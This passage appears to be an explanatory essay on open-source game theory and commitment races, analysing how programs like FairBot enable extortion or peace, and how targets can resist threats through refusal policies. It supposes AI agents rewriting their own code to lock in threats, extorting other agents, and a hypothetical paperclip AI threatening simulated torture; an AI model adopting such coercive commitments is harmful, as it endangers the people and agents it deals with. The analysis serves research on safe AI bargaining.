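| Extortion | V refuses, so X gets at most 100 instead of 199 | X fights, so V gets 0 instead of 1 |
| Peace | V still refuses, so X gets at most 100 | X still keeps the peace, so V gets at most 100 |

Nobody gains in any of the four cases, so extortion and peace are both program equilibria.

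Without transparency, only the peaceful outcome is an equilibrium, because X would never fight and V would have no reason to pay. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium in which nobody acts at random remains an equilibrium when the programs become readable. The peaceful outcome is such an equilibrium, so it remains possible under transparency, although extortion becomes possible too.

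It also doesn't show the players which equilibrium to expect. If X submits its extortion program and V submits the one that always refuses, they go to war and both get 0. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) make the general point in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a player who is told it has no reason to deviate as long as the others don't still needs some reason to believe that the others will play their parts.

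### Löb's theorem and FairBot

The extortion programs are brittle. If V's designer adds a comment to V's source code, X no longer recognises the program and goes to war, even though V would have paid. An extorter that wants the 199 units needs to respond to V's behaviour rather than its exact source code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

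Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. By Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove "if □*p*, then *p*", where □*p* means "there is a proof of *p*", it can prove *p* itself.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then takes three steps:

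1. By the way FairBot works, if □A then B, and if □B then A.
2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of A and a proof of B. So if □(A and B), then A and B.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The argument depends only on how the programs behave, so the FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems, within limits.

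Barasz and colleagues prove this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the three steps of the proof don't use the payoffs. Suppose X keeps the peace if it can prove that V will pay, and otherwise fights. V pays if it can prove that X will keep the peace, and otherwise refuses. If we replace "cooperates" with "keeps the peace" for X and "pays" for V, the same proof gives (199, 1), so Löb's theorem makes extortion robust as well as cooperation. This outcome is an equilibrium too, since a V that refused would get 0 and X can't get more than 199.

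This V has a fault, because it would also pay an X that never fights anyone. FairBot has a similar fault, because it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. A V designed like PrudentBot would pay only if X would have fought a V that always refused, so X would have to keep its threat to get paid.

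Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. V's designer therefore can't avoid the problem by finding such a program. They also say that in other games, programs like FairBot leave the players with a coordination or bargaining problem and don't indicate how to solve it. For X and V, that problem is how much V should pay, if anything.

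### An extorter that needs proof of payment

The X just described fights anyone whose payment it can't prove. A more careful extorter would read V's program first, and bind itself to fight after a refusal only if it could prove that V would then pay. Otherwise it would leave V alone. Barasz and colleagues don't consider such an extorter, but their methods show what it would do:

| | V makes its best reply to X's threat | V always refuses |
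|---|---|---|
| X threatens only if it can prove that V would pay | 199, 1 | 100, 100 |
| X fights unless it can prove that V will pay | 199, 1 | 0, 0 |

If V makes its best reply, it pays, because paying leaves it with 1 unit and refusing leaves it with 0. X can prove this by following V's calculation, so it adopts the threat. If V always refuses, X cannot prove that V would pay, assuming again that the system proves only true statements. X then has no reason to threaten, and both keep their 100 units. Because X threatens only when it can prove that V will pay, it never ends up in a war.

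V doesn't have to see the threat for the extortion to work. Suppose V pays if it can prove that X will threaten it, and otherwise refuses. X threatens if it can prove that V will pay, so each action follows from a proof of the other, just as with two FairBots. By Löb's theorem, X threatens and V pays, even though it seems sensible for V to pay only when it is certain of the threat. If V had been unwilling to act on a proof of the threat, X could not have proved that V would pay, and would not have threatened it.

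A more cautious V might pay unless it can prove that X won't threaten it. To prove this, V would have to show that X has no proof that V will pay. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that any particular statement is unprovable within it, so V finds no such proof and pays. X can't prove that V will pay either, since that would amount to proving the system's own consistency. X therefore never makes a threat, but it still collects 99 units.

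In all these cases, V's designer could have kept 100 units by submitting a program that always refuses. The careful extorter and the constant refuser therefore form an equilibrium with payoffs (100, 100), while the careful extorter and a V that pays do not. As with Son-of-CDT, if V's designer knows X's rule, X can extort something only if it is prepared to fight programs that refuse.

### Simulating the other program

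An agent may be unable to prove much about a large neural network, but it can still run one. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids an endless regress of simulations. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The simulated opponent may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of the programs cooperates without running a simulation, and the chain ends.

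Suppose X uses this method, keeping the peace if the simulated V pays and fighting if it refuses. A V that always refuses gets 100ε on average, because X sometimes keeps the peace without running the simulation. Paying gets V only 1 unit, so X needs an ε below 0.01 to make paying the better choice.

Even then, V can do better by tossing a coin to decide whether to pay. The simulated V and the real V toss separate coins. X keeps the peace about half the time, and V then has an even chance of ending with 100 units or 1, so it gets about 25 units on average. This simple extorter therefore can't hold V down to 1 unit. (An X that demanded proof could never prove that the coin-tosser would pay, and would always fight it.)

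Cooper and colleagues improve the method by letting both programs read the same sequence of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. It simulates those rounds, then acts on the full record. A program cannot distinguish a real round from a simulated one. The simulator also marks any action that might have depended on a private coin toss, so X can punish V for tossing one.

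Such programs can provably produce any feasible outcome in which each player gets strictly more than its minimax value. This theorem covers every game, so it applies to threats, although the main example given for it is about cooperation. Extortion at (199, 1) meets the condition. Peace at (100, 100) doesn't, because X gets exactly its minimax value, but the two programs that ignore each other produce it anyway. Without shared randomness, simulation can't produce everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and nobody has worked out exactly what it can produce.

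### Limited searches

FairBot as described so far may search proofs of any length, which no physical machine could do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters and proves a version of Löb's theorem for such searches. If *k* is large enough, two FairBots still cooperate, and so do many pairs of fair programs with different code. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two limited FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

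Critch and colleagues compare this limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its mirror image CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). When *k* is large, two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems nicer because it cooperates by default. A proof that both will defect makes both defect, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

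These results are about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but X and V could fail in the same way. Suppose X keeps the peace unless it can prove that V will refuse, and V pays unless it can prove that X will fight anyway. By the same argument, X proves that V will refuse and V proves that X will fight anyway, so V refuses and X fights. This isn't an equilibrium, since X would do better by always keeping the peace, but both rules sound reasonable, and designers who didn't know the theorem might submit these programs by mistake.

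The limit also matters if V's code is hard to understand. Critch and colleagues note that a CUPOD limited to proofs of 10 characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because a proof of defection won't fit. With a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. Now suppose V would pay, but any proof of this is too long for X. The careful extorter leaves V alone, and V keeps 100 units. The extorter that fights without proof of payment attacks V, and V gets 0. V's designer would want to write obscure code when facing the careful extorter and clear code when facing the other.

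Some matches are still hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues solved one of the open problems by showing that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. But they also found that proving a search will fail may take a longer proof than the search allows. When one program's choice depends on another's failed search, as with the timid V above, the outcome can depend on an unsolved problem in logic about the length of such proofs.

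### Private information

Agents that can read each other's commitments may still not know other facts. Suppose V has a hidden fortress that would leave it with 20 units after a war instead of 0. X doesn't know this and demands 99. Giving in would leave V with 1 unit, so V refuses and they go to war. If X had known about the fortress, it could have demanded 79 and left V with 21.

But V might not want to show X the fortress. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. One could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point. So it keeps them out, and if its rival thinks the army is unlikely enough to be strong, the two fight a war that neither would have wanted if both had known the facts.

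DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reveals its private information only to devices that will do the same and carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits anything else, the others tell it nothing and hold it to the lowest payoff they can. Their folk theorem for these devices shows that an equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it would get under this punishment. This includes every efficient outcome.

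The theorem is intended to show how well agents could cooperate, and the paper doesn't discuss extortion. But punishment enforces these agreements, and for V the worst punishment is war. X could submit a device that fights unless V reveals the fortress and pays 79. That would save both from an accidental war but also make X's extortion more reliable. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, the players still need some way to agree on one.

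Conditional disclosure also doesn't let V hide its program. The devices have to recognise each other before they reveal anything, and an agent that shares its source code may also give away its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something it shouldn't. V could protect the location of its fortress in this way, but not the largest sum it would pay if that number is part of the strategy X has to inspect.

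### Partial transparency

In practice, agents will often know only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by having each program assign probabilities to the programs it might be facing. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program that this partial knowledge removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Their experiments used eight programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of which cooperated only if its partner was sufficiently likely to be suitable. When the required probability was 0.8 and the information was about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. None of the experiments involved threats, but if threats follow the same pattern, V would pay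 99 units only when transparency was nearly complete, because it has to be more than 99 per cent sure that X will fight.

One of their theorems does apply directly to X and V. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always switch to a program that takes whatever action the player chooses but looks the same to the other player. The theorem shows that in an equilibrium where the players choose their programs without randomising, such a player's action must be its best reply to the other's.

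Suppose V has undetectable deviations. Extortion would require V to pay while X keeps the peace, but V's best reply to peace is to refuse, so this can't be an equilibrium. The only outcome left is (100, 100). V is safe because X can't tell a program that pays from one that only appears to. This doesn't help V if X has a fleet in orbit and can see whether the 99 units have arrived, but it could matter if X has to judge from V's program alone.

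Extortion is still an equilibrium if X can read V's program but V can't read X's. X submits a program that fights unless V's program pays, and V submits one that always pays. Neither gains by switching programs, because V would get 0 by refusing and X already gets 199, the most it can get. But X would also get 199 if it secretly switched to a program that never fights, and V pays only because an equilibrium assumes that V's expectations about X are correct. If V can read X's program and pays only real extorters, X has a reason to keep the threat, because dropping it would lose X 99 units.

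## Is it better to commit early or to think first?

When programs can read each other, the outcome may be extortion or peace, depending on who adapts to whom. X and V each do better if the other adapts. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as soon as possible, before they know enough to choose well.

### Bullies and cowards

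Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. He calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it will choose a bad outcome over a worse one even if somebody set up the choice out of malice.

He describes these agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Reputation usually restrains such agents. Even a purely consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are very high, as they are for V.

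The usual example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Both drivers know this, so both want to do it first, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a 2024 essay by the researcher Martín Soto, went back and forth between two rules for playing chicken, neither of which seemed right. Swerving is the best reply to a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel, but an agent known to reason this way encourages everyone it meets to throw out theirs. An agent that refuses to swerve for such drivers is no better than a driver with no wheel, and two drivers with no wheel crash.

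Kokotajlo argues that although people seldom threaten each other or fight costly wars, the same may not hold for AIs, because people can't bind themselves nearly as well as an AI that can alter its own code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it. He adds that AIs may be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputations. People also do fight, especially where there is no government to stop them.

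Another objection is that an intelligent agent would see the danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo agrees that it would weigh the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early. But because each agent gains by committing before the others, it still commits sooner than would be best for the group, which would benefit if everyone learned more first. An AI might therefore make its most important commitments while it was still less wise, in some ways, than the people who built it.

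Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that behave like idiots when somebody appears to be committed. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope, which is why he had limited his argument to consequentialists. He was less sure about the AIs that people will actually build, because experts asked to define rationality would offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which are consequentialist in his sense. Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory.

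### Earlier in logical time

In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" and "later" refer to logical time, not clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and, at each point, adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far. Agent X is earlier than agent V in logical time if X fixes its policy without taking V's into account and V takes X's into account before fixing its own.

X is a million years older than V in all three of these cases, but it is earlier in logical time only in the first:

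| What X does | What V does | Result (X, V) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the threat without modelling V | Reads X's program, then chooses the best reply | 199, 1 |
| Models the agents that may arise later, then chooses the best reply | Commits to refusing without modelling X | 100, 100 |
| Commits to the threat without modelling V | Commits to refusing without modelling X | 0, 0 |

In the middle row, the younger agent moves first, because X used its head start to study agents whose refusal it could foresee. So the claim that older agents have leverage over younger ones depends on a guess about how the older ones used theirs.

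As before, V needs a decision theory other than CDT to see any point in refusing, and X has to model V in enough detail to predict the refusal.

Thinking can also delay an agent's commitment. No real agent can work out all the consequences of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory and other programs before it commits. Kokotajlo believes acausal bargaining makes this decision harder because other agents may be following V's reasoning and basing their decisions on it. V therefore can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before it thinks further.

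### The predictor that loses

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a game, later used by Soares and Fallenstein, in which the better thinker can lose. A human and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The AI uses updateless decision theory and can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the AI and knows only that it is a very powerful predictor.

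Here is what the AI should do once it has predicted the human's number:

| Human writes | AI's best reply | Human gets | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 8 | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | None is better than another | $10 if the AI writes 0, otherwise nothing | $0 |

The human reasons that the AI will predict whatever he writes and choose its best response, so he can safely write 9. The AI predicts this and writes 1. He doesn't write 10 because the AI would then have no reason to keep the total within the limit. X demands 99 units instead of 100 for the same reason.

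Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at predicting. The AI would have done better if the human had believed that it always wrote 5, since he would then have written 5 too. The AI loses because the human knows it will adapt. Being updateless doesn't help the AI, because the human bases his choice on a general belief about AIs of this kind and would have written 9 even if this one had been going to write 5.

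The human's method is dangerous if he wrongly believes his opponent is a perfect predictor. If two people made this mistake about each other, both would write 9 and get nothing.

In 2026, Dai raised a related worry that an AI might solve decision theory badly. He was less concerned that it would choose CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as weakening its bargaining position by simulating another agent for too long.

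Suppose V simulates X to find out what X will do. If V is going to stop before X decides anything, X gains nothing from a commitment, because V won't see it. But if X can tell that V will keep watching until X decides, X can count on V learning of any commitment it makes. X therefore commits to accepting nothing less than 99 units, a threat it would have had no reason to make if V were going to stop earlier.

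V could avoid this by thinking less, but X's choice may be correlated with V's. A participant in a 2009 discussion pointed out that an agent using timeless decision theory can't always gain by using less computing power, because its opponents may decide to use less for the same reason. An agent that recognised this might keep thinking, which could slow the race. A later commenter saw this as a possible solution, but one that would be hard to rely on. An AI's designers would have to reason this way to decide how much their AI should think before it made any commitments.

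### Two ideas of a fair share

Agents can end up at war even if neither wants to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

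Both solutions are standard answers to the question of how two parties should divide the benefits of an agreement. They measure each party's gain from the *disagreement point*, which is what each would have without an agreement:

- The Nash solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's maximum gain is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

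Suppose X and V can produce 90 new units by working together and none by working separately. X can use any number of them, but V has no use for more than 45. Here are two ways to divide them:

| X gets | V gets | Product of gains | X's share of its maximum | V's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If V could use all 90 units, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would both give each side 45. The top row is the Nash solution, which V's limit doesn't change because the limit only excludes divisions that give V more than half. The bottom row is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives V half as much as X because the most V could gain is half the most X could gain.

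Suppose X has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and V to the Nash solution. X claims 60 of the 90 new units and V claims 45, for a total of 105. X thinks V is entitled to only 30, and V thinks X is entitled to only 45, so each considers the other a bully. If both have promised to go to war with bullies, they lose the 90 new units and the 200 they already had. Either agent would have done much better by accepting the other's idea of fairness.

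They might also disagree about the disagreement point. In X's original demand, suppose V could hand over up to 100 units. If no agreement means peace, any transfer leaves V worse off, so neither solution requires one. If no agreement means war, both agents start from 0. The Nash solution still lets V keep all its units, because 100 × 100 is the largest possible product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives X twice as much as V, because X could get up to 200 and V only 100. V would have to hand over a third of its units, and X could sincerely call this fair.

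More flexible commitments might prevent such wars. One commenter suggested that an agent could promise to agree with each future partner on a description of the facts, and then apply an accepted solution to it. This would let the agent postpone judging the facts, but it would still have to decide which solutions to accept.

Another commenter proposed adding exceptions, so that an agent could adapt to commitments it hadn't thought of. The reply was that an agent might need a very long time to think of the right exceptions. Meanwhile, it might realise that a certain kind of agent would threaten it whatever it did, and make an exception for that agent too, which would put V back to paying.

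### What the prior decides

Soto argues that updatelessness moves the problem into the agent's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it learns anything, rather than solving it. An updateless V doesn't have to treat X's commitment as the starting point for its decision, but it follows the policy that is best according to its prior, so it does badly if that prior is badly wrong.

Here is a case in which two updateless agents go to war:

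- Before X knows anything about V, it thinks that 60 per cent of targets would pay. Threatening then brings it 0.6 × 199 = 119.4 units on average, compared with 100 for leaving V alone. It commits to the threat.
- Before V knows anything about X, it thinks that refusing would lower the chance of a threat from 50 to 40 per cent, which is more than enough to make refusing the better policy. It commits to refusing.

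Both calculated correctly and still end up with nothing. If V had thought that refusing would lower the chance only to 49.9 per cent, it would have expected 50.1 units from refusing and 50.5 from paying, and would have paid. The same decision theory therefore recommends opposite policies depending on what V believed before it had any evidence about X.

Waiting for more evidence also has a disadvantage. Soto illustrates this with a version of Omega's coin game that uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent that doesn't know the digit thinks it is equally likely to be odd or even, and wants to commit to paying if it loses. Once it knows the digit and acts on that knowledge, it no longer has a reason to pay. But the digit might be useful for something else. V faces the same trade-off with every fact it might learn about X. If V lets its behaviour depend on the fact, it can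 give the best reply, but X may be able to exploit this.

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that he didn't recognise updatelessness as a fear of information. A rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent is punishing it for what it knows and losing out by doing so. An updateless agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it can learn the digit of pi and still pay.

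Soto agreed, and admitted that he had sometimes caricatured the updateless agent as scared. But he argued that the agent still has to decide in advance which of its future actions should depend on which information. No rule for deciding this works whatever the agent believes, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Yudkowsky's reply shows that V can safely read X's program if V has already chosen the right policy, but not how V should choose it.

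V can't escape by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Soto points out that this decision would depend on everything V had learned, so X could exploit that dependence instead. If the decision didn't depend on what V had learned, V would still be following its prior.

Another commenter proposed that agents be updateless about their observations but update on their own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would do badly in games like the one with the digit of pi, but the commenter thought these would be rare and was willing to accept the loss.

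Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. He also worried that other agents might refuse to give up the advantage of ignoring what they had calculated. The proposal is also weak against acausal extortion, because V may learn of X's threat entirely by calculation. An agent that updates on what it calculates would then treat the threat as a fact and give in. It would refuse only if somebody had told it of the threat.

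Soto also questions whether intelligence alone would let superintelligences solve these problems. Getting better at Go helps a player beat humans, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a little more than their share. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and avoid commitment races.

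He isn't sure what kind of agent would survive in the long run either. Agents that rely entirely on their priors may destroy themselves in wars, while those that always adapt may lose most of their resources to extorters.

### Committing before looking

A LessWrong essay of April 2025 argued that agents don't need to hurry to commit. On this view, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other agents' commitments by simulating them, and before its own reasoning becomes too complicated for them to simulate. A superintelligence could therefore think about game theory for as long as it liked, bind itself to refuse threats, and only then look at other agents.

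The essay illustrates this with a story set in 2050. A friendly superintelligence simulates ways history might have gone, and in one simulation it finds a hostile AI that wants only paperclips. The hostile AI has guessed that somebody would simulate it, and it warns its audience that versions of it elsewhere will simulate people and torture those who don't make paperclips. The humans check its code, find that the threat is sincere, and give in. According to the essay, their mistake was to look before they had committed themselves. If they had first bound themselves never to give in, and to retaliate if harmed, the hostile AI would have had nothing to gain by threatening them.

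The day after publishing the essay, its author became less confident and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent. The solution assumes that both sides can think clearly about what to commit to, and then commit, without accidentally imagining each other. If V imagines X accurately enough while still deciding what to commit to, X can already threaten V.

That assumption is doubtful. Soto observes that even thinking about an opponent's basic incentives is a very rough simulation of that opponent. V can work out from a small table that an extorter with these payoffs would demand 99 units, without a detailed model of X. To choose a good policy, V has to think about what kinds of agents it might meet, and it would be hard to do this for long without thinking of X.

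Kokotajlo has suggested a milder form of the same precaution, in which an AI keeps thinking but puts off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do. This could work if the AI adopts the rule before it learns too much, though it would still have to work out which thoughts to avoid without thinking them.

The 2025 proposal also makes punishment proportional, to limit the damage when two agents both commit before looking and make incompatible claims. Suppose each claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, then destroys a further 0.5 per cent of the pie for every 1 per cent its own share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so only 6 per cent of the pie is lost.

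The additional punishment is meant to discourage greed. Without it, an agent could claim 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 if the other agent claimed only 30, and it would still get 49 if the other agent claimed 51.

X claims 60 of the 90 new units and V claims 45, so the same rule leaves X with 30 and V with 15. They destroy half of what they produced but keep their original 100 units each, which is much better than a war. Larger disagreements destroy far more. Two agents that each claim 60 per cent of a pie get 20 per cent each.

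The author expects superintelligences to make claims that nearly match, because each will understand the other's biases and allow for them. But this would require them to model each other before committing, which goes against the proposal's advice.

Three days after the first correction, the author reported another flaw that might be fatal. The essay no longer claims that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by committing before it simulates others. It now claims only that if both sides race to commit and their claims overlap slightly, proportional punishment keeps the overlap from turning into a disaster. This works only if both sides have adopted such a rule. If X has already committed itself to total war against anyone who won't pay 99 units, V's restraint won't limit the damage.

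## How can a threatened agent protect itself?

The simplest protection is a *refusal policy*, a commitment not to meet demands backed by threats, even when refusing leaves the agent worse off in a particular case. If the extorter X foresees that its target V will refuse, X has nothing to gain from a threat and leaves V alone. For this, V needs only a program that X can read or predict.

A policy of refusing blackmail must still hold when following it would hurt the agent. The philosopher Pruss (2015) points out that an agent able to adopt such a policy may also be able to drop it, and that it would benefit from doing so once the blackmail has arrived. If V can edit its rule when X's fleet appears, X can foresee the edit. Pruss explores a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function, the measure of what it wants. V would need only a small change of this kind to refuse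 a demand for 99 units. Paying would leave it with 1 unit and war would leave it with nothing, so it refuses if it values keeping its commitment at more than 1 unit. To refuse a demand for 20, it would have to value the commitment at more than 80.

An extorter might also try to avoid learning V's policy. One LessWrong discussion considered whether a blackmailer could succeed by hiding that it had heard of the target's commitment, or by erasing the memory. The reply was that the target should refuse anyway. If V made an exception for extorters that didn't know its policy, X would have a reason to avoid learning it or to forget it.

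### When the extorter commits too

X can use the same trick. In another LessWrong discussion, a new mayor with dark secrets undergoes hypnosis on a live broadcast and becomes unable to give in to blackmail. Nobody in the story can break a hypnotic suggestion, so the blackmailers give up, and soon every new mayor does the same. Then, on election night, one new mayor receives a video of the local crime boss being hypnotized to blackmail the mayor even if the mayor can't give in. The mayor had planned to undergo hypnosis on the first day in office, but doing so would now guarantee disaster.

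X and V have the same options:

| | V refuses everyone | V pays only an X that would threaten even a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| X threatens only those who would pay | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| X threatens everyone | 0, 0 | 199, 1 |

X and V faced these same results at the start, when X could threaten or not and V could pay or not. They are now playing the same game, but choosing between commitments instead of actions. V could also commit to refusing extorters who became stubborn in order to defeat refusers, and X could find an answer to that too.

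One participant considered pairs of tiny programs that each output 1 or 0. The meaning of the digits is arbitrary, so an abstract proof that a target can always protect itself would also prove that an extorter can always succeed. The participant guessed that two very advanced agents would notice this symmetry and compromise, but disliked the compromise they might reach if only one of them could threaten. The stronger agent, X, might make half the threats it could, and the weaker agent, V, might pay every time, leaving X with an average of 149.5 units and V with 50.5.

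Even if the two programs are symmetrical, V has much less to lose by resisting a demand for 99 units than X has by making it. If both hold firm, X gives up the 100 units it could have had by leaving V alone, while V gives up only the 1 unit it could have kept by paying. V doesn't have this advantage against a demand for 1 unit, because it would be risking 99 units to save 1.

*The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes what an extorter needs to win. A Baron threatens to reveal his affair with a Countess unless she pays him 10. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. The Baron chooses his tactic as X chose its rule, by working out her best reply to each one, so he makes the threat and she pays. His act can depend on hers, and he knows that she takes his tactic as fixed. The post calls this position a "superior epistemic vantage".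 Two agents can't hold it over each other, because they can't both be right that the other treats their decision as fixed.

The Countess pays because her program takes the Baron's tactic as given. One reader pointed out that the model shows only that the Baron can blackmail a Countess built this way. Another suggested a better design, in which the Countess would refuse anyone who wouldn't have threatened someone committed to refusing. She would still pay those who would have threatened her regardless, unless somebody had deliberately made them that way.

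This policy would let V pay an X that evolved to be warlike, and so keep 1 unit instead of 0. V would refuse an X that made itself warlike to get paid, so X would have no reason to change itself. But V would need to know X's history, and X would have a strong incentive to fake it.

DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that using a logical decision theory isn't enough to ensure that intelligent agents avoid these clashes. Some writers on LessWrong expect such agents to all make fair demands, but two agents can share a decision theory and still model a bargaining problem differently or start from different priors. V may therefore learn little about what X will do from its own decision to be fair. Soto also argued that updatelessness doesn't remove this problem. DiGiovanni does expect smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict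 in most cases, but for a different reason than these writers give.

One reader replied that V doesn't need such a close link with X. X might simulate V and see that V won't accept an unfair demand, or it might have learned that most agents won't. Both are good reasons for X to be careful, but they don't guarantee that it will be. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that an AI might be able to take power without being good at avoiding failed bargains, so early powerful AIs may be bad at it.

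### Refusing some of the time

If V always refuses and X makes its threat anyway, V loses everything, even if X wanted only 20 units. V can lose less on average by sometimes giving in, as long as it doesn't give in often enough for X to profit.

Suppose X demands *d* units and V pays with probability *q*. X gets 100 + *d* if V pays and 0 if they fight, so it averages *q*(100 + *d*). Leaving V alone would have given X 100. X therefore expects no gain as long as

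*q* ≤ 100/(100 + *d*).

Here is how V does if it pays as often as this rule allows and X threatens it anyway:

| Demand | V's chance of paying | V's average result | V's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 81.8 | 18.2 |

Graded refusal loses V 200*d*/(100 + *d*) units, where *d* is the size of the demand. Always refusing would lose it 100, and always paying would lose it *d*. If X demands 99 units, the three losses are nearly equal. If X demands 20, graded refusal saves V two thirds of what it would lose by always refusing, and X still has nothing to gain.

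At exactly these probabilities, X does equally well whether or not it makes the threat, so V should pay slightly less often. If V pays a demand for 20 with probability 0.82, X averages 98.4 units, which is less than it would get by not making the threat.

The idea comes from discussions of the ultimatum game. Yudkowsky explained it in the online fiction planecrash, using an example in which children divide 12 sweets. A child offered 5 sweets instead of a fair 6 should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that the other child, who wanted 7, gets slightly less than 6 on average. Similarly, someone offered $4 out of $10 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6.

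A later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the rule to threats, using a game of Chicken. A driver who refuses to swerve gains 5 if the other swerves, and each loses 100 in a crash. If a fair result is worth 2 to each, the rule tells the other driver to swerve 97 per cent of the time. The stubborn driver then averages 1.85, which is less than the fair result. Following the rule against this opponent leads to a crash 3 per cent of the time, whereas never swerving would lead to one every time.

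The essay recommends treating a stubborn opponent like any other opponent, even if it is only a stone with "Threat" written on it. The rule also makes honest disagreements about fairness less destructive, because the agent usually gives in to a slightly unfair demand.

X can't get around the rule by asking for 99 units in instalments. After V has paid the first 20, X has 120 units to lose, so V should pay the next 20 with a probability of at most 120/140. The probabilities multiply to give the same limit as before:

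(100/120) × (120/140) × (140/160) × (160/180) × (180/199) = 100/199.

But V has to know what war would cost X. If war would leave X with *w* units, the limit becomes

*q* ≤ (100 − *w*)/(100 + *d* − *w*).

If X has a hidden reserve and would keep 60 units after a war, V should pay a demand for 20 no more than two thirds of the time. If V doesn't know about the reserve and pays five times in six, X averages 110 units, compared with 100 if it makes no threat, so the threat is profitable. If X would lose nothing in a war, V should never pay, because any chance of payment would make the threat profitable. The essay recommends refusing whenever the target knows nothing about the other side's payoffs.

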